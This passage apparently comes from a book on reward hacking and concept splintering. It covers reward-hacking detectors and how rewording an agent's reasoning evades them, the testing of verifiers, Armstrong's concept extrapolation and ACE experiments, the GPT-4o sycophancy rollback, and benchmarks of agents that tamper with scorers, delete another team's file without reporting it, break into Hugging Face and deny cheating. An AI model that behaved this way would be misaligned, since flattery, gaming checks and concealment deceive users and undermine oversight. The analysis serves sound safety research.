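Using a large language model to read every conversation soon becomes expensive. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a much smaller model, with 14 million parameters, on a laptop in 15 hours. It reads records of AI agents doing command-line tasks and estimates whether the agents cheated. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 83% of the hacks. Its AUC was 0.947, while a large language model reached 0.951 on a similar set of records at roughly 10,000 times the cost.

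The small model depends heavily on what agents write about their own reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed that text, the AUC fell to 0.62, and training a new version without the text raised it only to 0.76. Rewording the reasoning in 30 detected hacks made the model miss 7 of them, and changing one token in an artificial sequence raised the estimated probability of a hack from 0.3% to 88%. The model is better suited to screening agents that don't try to hide their hacks than to catching agents that do.

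Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bad episodes and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If 1% of 10,000 episodes are bad, it catches 90 of the 100 bad ones but also flags 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 90 of its 585 alarms are right. In general, if p is the share of bad episodes, the share of alarms that are right is

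0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p))

| Share of episodes that are bad | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% |

Researchers often test detectors on sets with many bad cases. Beigi and colleagues, for example, used 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits. About a third of Belenky and colleagues' test records were hacks, and at that rate nearly 90% of their detector's alarms would be right. If only 1% of an organization's records were hacks, about 14% of the alarms would be right.

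A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still save a lot of work. Reading the 585 flagged episodes turns up 90 bad ones, compared with about six in 585 episodes chosen at random. A second detector of the same quality would reduce the 585 alarms to about 106, of which 81 would be correct, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's.

The overall alarm rate is also informative, even though most individual alarms are false. If the share of bad episodes doubles from 1% to 2%, this detector's alarm rate rises from 5.9% to 6.7%, a change of about 2.5 standard errors with 10,000 episodes in each period. This assumes that the detector's error rates stay the same, which is doubtful if the system's behavior is changing.

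The clinic needs a doctor's opinion before acting on an alarm. If falsely reassuring replies make up 0.1% to 0.5% of the total, only about 2% to 8% of alarms will be right. If the clinic automatically blocked every flagged reply, most of the blocked replies would be good explanations.

### Testing the detectors themselves

A detector needs regular testing. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows how testing it on the system's latest output can go wrong because the system has improved.

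Suppose an explanation is good only if it includes the right warning and states the right dose, and the clinic has an automatic checker for warnings. The developer tests this checker by how well it separates good explanations from bad ones. As the assistant learns to include warnings, more and more of the remaining bad explanations have the right warning and the wrong dose. The checker gives these the same mark as good explanations, as it should. If q is the share of bad explanations that contain the right warning, a perfect checker has an AUC of

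1 − q/2

The AUC is 0.9 at q = 0.2 and 0.52 at q = 0.96, which is barely better than guessing. In one of Cieślak and Łubiński's experiments, a perfect checker's AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.52 as the policy improved.

Such a test can also favor a worse checker. For a set of online comments, the researchers defined a good comment as one that expressed neither annoyance nor gratitude. A checker for annoyance had an AUC of 0.68 at detecting annoyance, while another that also used information about gratitude had an AUC of 0.57. But at separating good comments from bad ones, the first checker scored 0.44 and the second 0.68.

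A developer who misreads the low figure may retrain the warning checker on recent explanations. Almost all of these include a warning, so the checker can stop recognizing when one is missing. If an update to the assistant later brings the problem back, nobody will notice. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each checker on the specific failure it should catch, and keeping known examples of that failure in both the test set and the retraining data. For the clinic, this means saving the falsely reassuring replies that doctors found in the original assistant's output.

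### When both measures share a mistake

None of these methods can rule out a mistake shared by the score and the independent measure. Afrin and Shihab prove this for panels of judges. Whatever scores the judges give, the scores would be the same if an answer's true quality were one point lower than everyone believes and every judge's error were one point higher. No analysis of the scores alone can distinguish the two cases without further assumptions.

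Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiment has a mild version of this problem. The same language model graded the answers and detected the planted features. Its grade without the bonus is free of the planted flaw but may have other flaws. Since that grade counted towards the total, training could have exploited those other flaws, raising both scores equally.

Evidence helps most when it comes from a different kind of source than the score. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) suggests occasional checks that a computer can run exactly, fixed evaluators from an unrelated family of models, comparison with reliable documents, and periodic audits by experts. These checks don't have to cover every answer.

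An outside measure has errors too. If a developer treats one imperfect measure as the truth, its random errors look just like an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated. The developer calculates the judges' apparent errors against each measure separately, then checks how much the two sets of errors vary together. The measures' own random errors cancel out on average, leaving the judges' errors. The method can fail if both outside measures come from similar language models, because the measures' errors are then probably related.

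At the clinic, the doctors' audits and the satisfaction ratings could easily share a mistake, because a fluent, confident explanation may impress a busy doctor as much as a patient. Repeating the clinic's earlier phone calls to patients every few months would test what they understood, which neither the audits nor the ratings can establish.

Even the calls won't catch a mistake in the clinic's guidance on a medicine. The assistant will explain the mistaken guidance clearly, patients will repeat it correctly, and the doctors will approve it. Only the patients' health would reveal the error, so the clinic should also track hospital admissions, although these are rare and may take a year to show a change. All of these checks assume that the doctors still agree on what counts as a good explanation, and they may not if patients' circumstances change enough.

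## Noticing when the concept's terms no longer fit the situation

Armstrong points out that the word "honor" covered reputation, chastity, personal integrity, precedence over others and the duty to take revenge, yet most people in cultures built around honor would have felt sure they knew what it was. As long as these things went together, people could treat honor as a single thing and didn't have to choose between them. They no longer go together, so anyone who wanted to increase honor today would first have to decide which of them to increase.

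Armstrong expects the same to happen to happiness. Happy people now tend to have friends, good health, some freedom of action and a continuous sense of who they are, but future technology might separate these features. Would someone with constant pleasure and no continuity of experience be happy? Armstrong thinks this question has no answer yet, because people formed the concept in a world where the case never arose, and they will have to choose whether it applies. Some choices already look better than others. For example, a statue of a happy person clearly shouldn't count as happy.

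Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Extrapolation* that human concepts outside mathematics stand for collections of features that tend to occur together. A concept splinters when those features separate. Their example is death, which people before the twentieth century defined as the heart stopping. A police AI with that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Doctors now generally use brain death instead, and they may have to change the definition again if someone learns to repair brains. Nobody has gamed the score when a concept splinters, and audits don't help much, because the auditors no longer agree on what they are checking for.

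### A formal definition

Armstrong's four-part definition covers any picture of the world that lets someone predict some facts from others, whether a physical law, a person's everyday understanding or an AI system's internal model.

1. A model M consists of a set of features F, a set of environments E in which the model holds, and a rule Q that gives the probability of some facts given others. For the ideal gas law, F is pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, E is ordinary conditions, and Q is the law itself.
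2. A refinement M\* covers everything that M covered and predicts it at least as well. A map q translates situations in M\* back into the terms of M. The van der Waals equation refines the ideal gas law by adding the space that molecules take up, and q simply drops that feature.
3. A reward R, such as a proxy score, carries over to M\* as any reward R\* that gives the same answers wherever the old model applied. In symbols, R\*(e\*) = R(q(e\*)) for every situation e\* that q can translate. Armstrong calls R\* a refactoring of R. It is a natural refactoring if it has a simple definition in terms of simple features, and it may then differ from R by a small error.
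4. M\* splinters R if R has no natural refactoring, or if it has several that disagree about situations in M\*.

A concept can splinter because someone's model of the world has improved. The old reward wasn't wrong within the old model, but it doesn't specify how to treat distinctions that the old model couldn't express.

### Red cubes and blue eggs

In the sorting factory that Armstrong borrowed from Yudkowsky, every object so far has been one of two kinds. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and don't glow in the dark. Bleggs are furred blue eggs that contain vanadium and do glow. Suppose the workers consider only color and reward a robot for each red object it identifies. The robot's sensors record all five features.

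Counting red objects, cubes or smooth objects would all have given the same reward up to now. So would any weighted mix of the features whose weights add up to 1. For example, a mix could give 1 point for being a cube, half a point each for being smooth and not glowing, and minus 1 point for being red. This mix gets color backwards, but every rube still scores exactly 1. The mistake does no harm even if the robot can see only an object's color, because the robot can infer that a red object is probably a smooth cube that doesn't glow.

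Then a furred red egg arrives, which contains vanadium and doesn't glow.

| Reading of the reward | Ordinary rube | Ordinary blegg | Furred red egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cube | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't glow | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contains palladium | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The mix with color backwards | 1 | 0 | −½ |

The past cases can't show which row is right. Going by the majority of its features, the object would be a blegg, but that result would depend on which features the sensors happened to record.

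Extra detail doesn't always cause splintering. If the robot learns to distinguish red from reddish purple, and every reddish-purple object is also a smooth cube, the readings still agree.

A gradual change can hide the problem. Suppose the robot at first records only color, and encounters objects of every combination of color and shape. It carries the reward over as "count red objects", the only interpretation it can express. Later it gets a sensor for shape, and "count red objects" carries over again without conflict. If it had gone back to the original training cases, it would have found that "count cubes" fits them equally well. Armstrong concludes that a system should look for splintering by comparing its current model with the original training cases, not with its latest version of the reward.

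### Listing the readings

A learning system may not flag any of this. Armstrong notes that an idealized learner, which only shifts probability between hypotheses, would move from classical to quantum physics without treating the change as special. Someone has to build in a check, which could be based on the formal definition.

1. Collect the cases in which people have already applied the concept and agreed on the answer.
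2. Write down the simple readings that give the right answer in all of those cases.
3. Apply each reading to the new case.
4. If the readings agree, keep using the concept. If they disagree, or if some of them give no answer at all, stop relying on the score for cases of this kind.

The second step is the hardest, partly because people overlook whatever was the same in every past case. Armstrong imagines training an AI to tell happy humans from sad ones. The examples include no robots, so the labels give the AI no reason to avoid replacing people with cheerful-looking robots. The list should therefore include readings that require the features shared by all past cases, such as "a happy human with a brain".

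Any data set also allows far more readings than anyone could write down. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on an AI safety podcast, Armstrong describes images that show either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two readings, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve in any digit could also be used to sort the images. New images without labels show which readings matter. If they contain a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits now give different answers, but there is still no need to separate the left half of a digit from the right.

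Software can help search for readings. *DIVERSE* adds adjustable layers to a trained model and searches for settings that keep its accuracy but change its behavior. Its developers tested it on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and small photographs. New cases on which the resulting versions of the model disagree are good candidates for human review.

No amount of old data can show which reading is right. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) proves a version of this for a broad class of models. Two models can match on every observed condition and still differ on unobserved ones, unless some further assumption links the unobserved conditions to the observed ones.

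### When the patients' agents send the ratings

Suppose patients of the invented clinic start using their own AI agents to book appointments, read the assistant's replies and submit the satisfaction ratings that train the reward model. Until now, "patient satisfaction" could have meant the rating submitted from the patient's account, how pleased the patient was on reading the reply, or how well the patient thinks, on reflection, the reply served them. Within the clinic's recorded range of validity, the three meanings had agreed closely enough that nobody needed to choose among them. The table applies all three to invented cases.

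| Case | Rating received | Pleased on reading | Judgment on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient reads the reply and rates it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The agent gives every reply five stars to stay on good terms with the clinic | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| The agent notices a missing warning that the patient overlooked | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| The agent reads the reply and gives the patient a two-line summary | 5 | No value | 3 |

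The test fails for all three kinds of agent rating. In the last row, one interpretation has no answer because the patient never read the reply. Discarding all agent ratings would not restore the old meaning, since the agent in the third row is a better judge than the patient.

The clinic could easily miss that agents have started submitting ratings, because the average might not change. If the clinic asked on the rating form who was submitting it, it would see the change on the first day. The clinic's written record doesn't mention agents, so their ratings already fall outside the range of validity.

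### People who haven't said and people who haven't decided

When an agent always gives five stars, the clinic can phone the patient, who can explain that the reply deserved a two. The agent that summarizes is a harder problem because it is unclear whether a satisfied patient should be one who liked the summary, one who would have liked the full reply, or one whose agent approved of it. Patients may never have thought about this, and their doctors may disagree.

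Armstrong invented a story in which both problems occur together. Developers train an AI chief executive to raise a company's share price. The AI has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, to serve as assistants and companions. The government bans the bears and the company closes, but the shareholders own the only existing ones, which bring them status and are excellent listeners. Asking the shareholders and comparing values would mostly settle whether this makes up for the lost shares. But most people have never faced the question of whether anyone should make such creatures, and Armstrong expects their answers to depend partly on whether they first think of pets, servants or medical research.

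This suggests that we can tell the two problems apart by asking the same people again with a different comparison in mind. If their answers stay the same, they probably knew what they wanted. If their answers change, a larger survey would mostly measure the effect of its own wording.

Even when people know what they want, a system can misread them if it assumes they understand a situation the way it does. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) simulated a demonstrator who preferred a pink goal but didn't understand the notches needed to reach it in some layouts, so went there in only one of three demonstrations. A method that considered only the demonstrator's choices wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that yellow was the favorite. A method that also estimated what the demonstrator understood identified pink as the favorite. At the clinic, a patient who lets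 an agent submit five-star ratings may not realize that the ratings influence later replies.

### What to do when readings disagree

The obvious response is to ask for clarification, and splintering helps a system decide when to ask. If it can't ask about everything, it should ask when its interpretations of the concept disagree and the choice between them affects what it does.

Until it gets an answer, the system can be cautious. Quantilizers leave open how cautious it should be. Armstrong proposes making a system more conservative as its reward splinters more, an idea close to inverse reward design. In the AXRP interview, he suggests combining the readings of the reward by adding the logarithms of their values. Suppose one plan is worth 100 on one reading and 1 on another, while a second plan is worth 30 on both. Adding the values ranks the first plan higher, by 101 to 60, but adding their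 logarithms ranks the second higher, by about 6.8 to 4.6. The method does badly when the readings are opposites, because anything good on one is bad on the other. Armstrong acknowledges this and calls the method a placeholder.

A system can also stay in situations where the readings agree. Armstrong describes this as finding a smaller set of environments in which the reward doesn't splinter, keeping the world inside that set, and pursuing the reward only there. He told AXRP that human rights have been fairly easy to extend, partly because the line between humans and other animals is clear. Extending them would have been much harder if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers. But a powerful system told to avoid such cases would have a reason to prevent changes that people want, so people should keep control over which situations to avoid.

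The remaining response is concept extrapolation, which means extending the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. A concept may have one clear successor, as mass and energy did when physicists adopted relativity, or several. The old idea of hot and cold led both to temperature in physics and to neuroscience's account of how warmth feels. Armstrong's favorite moral example is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The people who wrote the phrase did not intend that result, but it preserved much of the phrase's point.

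The clinic can use several of these responses at once. It stops training the reward model on ratings from agents but keeps using the version that learned from patients. That version predicts how patients react to replies they read themselves, so patients who read only a summary get drafts that the model hasn't selected. The clinic also phones some of them to ask what they understood. Meanwhile, doctors and patients discuss whether an agent may speak for a patient, because the developer shouldn't decide that alone.

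### Experiments on extrapolating concepts

Researchers have tested concept extrapolation in CoinRun, a simple computer game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to avoid enemies and reach a coin that was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" fitted its training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. More varied training made this less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin at random within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to pursue coins placed anywhere.

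That solution requires developers to know in advance which features will stop occurring together. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tests a method meant to work without that knowledge. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the end, then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, this time without receiving any reward. An algorithm called ACE compared the two sets of levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end. A cautious version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For another version, a person chose between the candidates after seeing one picture for each. The researchers then tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

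| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Average of both readings | 65.4% |
| One human choice between the readings | 71.7% |

The standard agent did little better than random moves to the right, which often hit the coin by accident. A single answer from a person helped much more. The final agent also trained for 100,000 steps in the new levels, so extra practice may explain part of its lead. But in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall, the final agent turned back for the coin. That is better evidence that its goal had changed. Armstrong works for Aligned AI, the company that owns ACE. The test also covered only one game, with two obvious readings of the goal.

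The algorithm in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) trains several classifiers together, all of which must fit the labeled examples. On new, unlabeled examples, it finds the cases where the classifiers already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently on those, leaving the others alone. The developer has to specify the minimum share of new cases on which the readings are likely to disagree.

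One test used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which waterbirds usually appear against water and land birds against land, so the labels can be read as the type of bird or the type of background. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduced DivDis and *Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced D-BAT, two earlier methods that also train classifiers to differ. The table shows each method's accuracy in percent, and the last column shows its accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

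| Method | Type of bird | Type of background | Type of bird, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, expecting at least 10% disagreement | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, expecting at least 50% disagreement | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

ACE improves on DivDis mainly by identifying the second reading, which a developer needs to offer people a choice. The results also depend heavily on the expected share of disagreement. In tests on six data sets where the two readings had always agreed during training, setting this share to 50% worked best when the readings disagreed on at least half of the new cases, but did poorly when they disagreed less often. A developer watching for the first signs of splintering would usually face rare disagreement.

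A second application is closer to the clinic's problem. A model learns from cases in which measurements of an outcome are accurate, then has to recognize cases in which someone has tampered with them. "The outcome was good" and "the measurements look good" agree in all the training cases. On one of two benchmarks, ACE's AUC was within a percentage point of the best method's. On the other, ACE clearly beat the simpler methods but not the best one. The best method used examples of partial tampering, in which some measurements still showed the true outcome. ACE didn't need these examples, so it might help against a system that leaves no such traces.

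Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers can also learn to disagree about something irrelevant. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found other weaknesses in such methods. Accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points when the second-best learning algorithm was used instead of the best one, and which algorithm was best depended on the unlabeled data. Generating more readings didn't solve the problem, so a long list of readings can still leave out the one people meant.

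### Objections to the definition

The weakest word in Armstrong's definition is "simple". The definition needs it because "count red objects, except this one" also fits every past case, so without it any new object would splinter any reward. But whether a reading looks simple depends on the features someone starts with. A rule about temperature may be simple when stated in terms of temperature and awkward when stated in terms of the difference from some standard temperature, or the reverse.

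Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong, raised a version of this problem. Someone who wants a high bank balance might want it high forever, or only until the Bitcoin blockchain, which grows almost every day, reaches a certain length. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore sudden reversals unless something in the person's behavior points to one. That seems right, but Filan also observed that a new feature can be irrelevant, like the length of the blockchain, or matter more than anything else, like whether people are still conscious. Armstrong agreed that human judgment tells these apart. The test therefore depends on someone's judgment of what could matter, which is a good reason to have patients and doctors, as well as engineers, draw up the list of readings.

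One reader objected that Armstrong treats being out of distribution and changing one's model as the same thing. Suppose a classifier trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs is shown a white cat. Its features and predictions are the same as before, so its model hasn't changed, but it is out of distribution. Armstrong replied that similar remedies might work for both problems. The reader agreed that they might once the system is in trouble, but argued that the distinction matters for prevention. A developer can keep a system from going out of distribution by watching or controlling what it encounters, but preventing problems from model changes requires changing how it learns. The clinic's software went out of distribution, because it stayed the same while the people and agents around it changed.

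The same reader warned that measures of uncertainty suppress many failures but will never catch all of them. Armstrong didn't dispute this and described detection as a matter of degree. The warning also applies to the list of readings, since they may all agree on a case that still differs in a way nobody listed.

Armstrong has doubts about the formalism because it is general enough to describate almost any change of model, which makes it easy to construct examples where extrapolation works and others where it can't. He thinks we will need experiments to learn which kind human values resemble. The examples from physics may be too encouraging, because the laws behind the older theories turned out to be surprisingly simple.

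### Would a capable AI share human concepts?

Armstrong's definition favors simple readings, but a reading that is simple for people may be complicated in an AI system's internal terms. If readings that are simple for the system are usually simple for people too, a system that picks the simplest extension of a concept will often pick one that people recognize. If not, it may extend the concept in a way that nobody would have thought to put on the list.

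The alignment researcher John Wentworth expects different kinds of mind to share most concepts because of the natural abstraction hypothesis. As *Natural Abstraction* states it, the hypothesis is that most physical systems affect distant things only through a small amount of summary information, and that many kinds of mind will learn to use roughly the same summaries. Someone across the room from a gas cylinder can be affected by its pressure but not by the position of each molecule, so any mind that has to predict the cylinder's effects has reason to form a concept of pressure.

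*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result that supports part of this. When two agents make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, the result gives conditions that guarantee one agent's variable is a function of the other's. The bias of a coin illustrates these conditions, since it accounts for everything that two long series of tosses have in common and can be estimated from either one. The guarantee survives small departures from the conditions, and no weaker conditions would provide it without further assumptions. But it covers only variables that meet the conditions, and nobody has shown that honesty or wellbeing does.

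In 2022, Yudkowsky described the thoughts of AI systems as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth gives this view a 10–20% chance of being basically right, and considers a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable if it is. If human concepts couldn't be translated faithfully into a system's terms, developers couldn't rely on it to follow instructions or care about humans, because "instructions" and "humans" are human concepts too. One reader replied that such a system couldn't learn from human science books, so it would take a long time to become dangerous.

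Yudkowsky's answer to Wentworth was milder than the 2022 statement. He wouldn't be surprised to find a concept of electrons in an AI system. He expects an AI's concepts to differ more from ours when they are about what one can do with things, and most when they are reflective, meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is reflective because it depends on who is trying to understand. He considers both human values and corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective. Another reader argued that a system that predicts people well needs some representation of what they value. This is plausible, but such a system needn't act on those values.

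Yudkowsky suspected that he and Wentworth disagreed more about whether training can reliably point a system at a concept, even when the system has it. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either. He hopes to look through a system's internal concepts for a good target and then redirect the system towards it, and *The Plan* still describes this hope in its 2025 update.

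Comparisons between AI models provide some evidence, but not the most useful kind. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they represent inputs similarly but reason differently. On a scale where 1 means the same internal structure, trained models averaged 0.612 and untrained ones 0.864. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the models' design rather than what they learn. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models grouped words for related topics, but only one reliably grouped disguised synonyms. This looks more like shared statistics about which words occur together than shared meaning.

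Agreement between models wouldn't show that they agree with people, either. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that two systems could learn the same distinction even though humans might have no adequate description of it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar internal structures don't establish what those structures represent. Even if two robots trained in the sorting factory had identical internal structures, an observer couldn't tell whether they had learned to recognize red things or cubes.

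The evidence doesn't settle the dispute, but even Yudkowsky's milder position gives a developer reason to be more suspicious of some concepts than others. He would expect an AI system to extend a concept like patient satisfaction to new cases differently than a person would, because satisfaction depends on the patient's state of mind. This concern applies less to whether a reply states the right dose of a medicine, which depends on facts outside anyone's mind.

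## Breakdowns in deployed systems and how to respond

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter people. It praised almost any idea, went along with users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published two accounts of the failure, so outsiders can trace it from the reward signals to the rollback.

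### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its Model Spec and popular with users. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's memory of users and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

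This can happen without anyone reducing the weight of the main signal. Suppose that signal gives an honest reply 1 point and a flattering one 0.4. One change introduces user feedback, which adds 0.5 to the honest reply and 0.9 to the flattering one. A second change adds 0.3 to the flattering reply only. The honest reply still scores higher with just the first change (1.5 to 1.3) or just the second (1 to 0.7). With both, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.6 to 1.5.

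OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before this longer account, OpenAI had simply blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behavior felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and the testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these vague doubts against the favorable test results, and it launched the update.

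The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting even delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

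### The missing check

A sycophancy test that could block the launch would probably have caught the problem. OpenAI had no such test in its launch process, although its researchers were studying related problems. Its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but nobody had to show that a new model complied. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Spec had an entire section on the behavior.

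Users noticed the change over a weekend, so the test wouldn't have needed to be very sensitive. OpenAI could have asked each question with and without the user's stated opinion, as Gaebler and colleagues did, and compared how often the old and new models changed their answers. It would have had to test the finished model, because each change might have passed on its own.

A larger A/B test wouldn't have helped much, because it would only have measured users' approval more precisely. OpenAI had trained the model partly on that approval, so the test had the same flaw as the training score.

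The expert testers provided a different kind of evidence, but they couldn't yet say what was wrong. If their doubts had automatically delayed the launch until someone investigated, OpenAI might also have found the problem. This rule would sometimes delay harmless changes that testers dislike. But a week's delay does little harm compared with a bad update to a product that OpenAI said 500 million people used each week.

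After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception or personality problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned early trials with volunteers, and promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations.

The plan in OpenAI's first account to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction is less convincing, because it would help with flattery that people tire of but not with flattery they continue to enjoy. OpenAI also acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. Flattering someone about a decision to leave their job may do much more harm than flattering them about a poem. The tests had not kept up with this wider range of use.

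### How often AI agents game their tasks

AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using tools, can also cheat on those tasks. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

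| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Cheating rates among Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so building capable agents doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. Small differences mean less because the estimates are imprecise. For example, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes a low rate more credible. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

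These rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios and may not match how often the same models cheat in real use. They also depend on how cheating is defined. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. AISI regards its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads the records can miss cases.

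In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An investigation by Redwood and the evaluator METR, cited in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026), found that the agents were largely trying to learn how the scorer worked.

Users' reports cover a wider range of problems but are weaker evidence. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, which it calls "Reports, not verified events." An AI classifier sorted the reports into overlapping categories, labeling 43.4% as overeagerness, 9.1% as sycophancy and 6.0% as reward hacking. It rated 3.4% of the reports as severe.

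These reports can't show how often failures happen because nobody knows how many uses of AI agents they came from. People are also more likely to report a deleted file than a compliment they enjoyed, so the collection probably understates sycophancy. It is most useful for suggesting failures that developers should test for.

### Choosing a response

A developer who finds a breakdown can return to an earlier version, stop using the system, restrict its uses, reduce the optimization pressure, patch the score or replace the concept. The choice depends largely on how much the developer knows about the cause, and the harm may continue while they investigate.

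A developer can return to an earlier version without first diagnosing the problem. OpenAI could do this within a day because it still had a version of GPT-4o that people had used without the same trouble. This is usually the best immediate response if such a version exists, but it won't help if the conditions in which that version worked have changed. When patients' own agents started submitting ratings at the invented clinic, for example, an older reward model trained on the same ratings would have had the same problem.

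Restoring the old software also does not remove what the faulty system produced. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that shared records of their work. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had previously seen an empty record. A developer should therefore delete cheats from anything that later agents will read, instead of only marking them as wrong.

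If every available version could do serious harm and nobody can detect that harm in time, the developer should stop using the system. People may rely on the service, so the developer should arrange a replacement in advance.

Narrowing the range of cases a system handles makes sense when its failures are concentrated in cases that someone can recognize beforehand. If an assistant fails mainly with new patients, the clinic can send those patients to a nurse and keep the assistant for the rest. If the failures are spread evenly, there is no obvious way to choose which cases to exclude.

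Reducing the pressure makes sense when an independent measure improved at first and then declined, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because some intermediate version was then better than both the baseline and the current one. If the measure fell from the start, reducing the pressure only reduces the damage. *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes steering training towards solutions where the reward model is more accurate, instead of penalizing movement away from the baseline. The method uses a theoretical link between the reward model's accuracy and the flatness of the solution, which is roughly how little the result changes when the model's settings change slightly.

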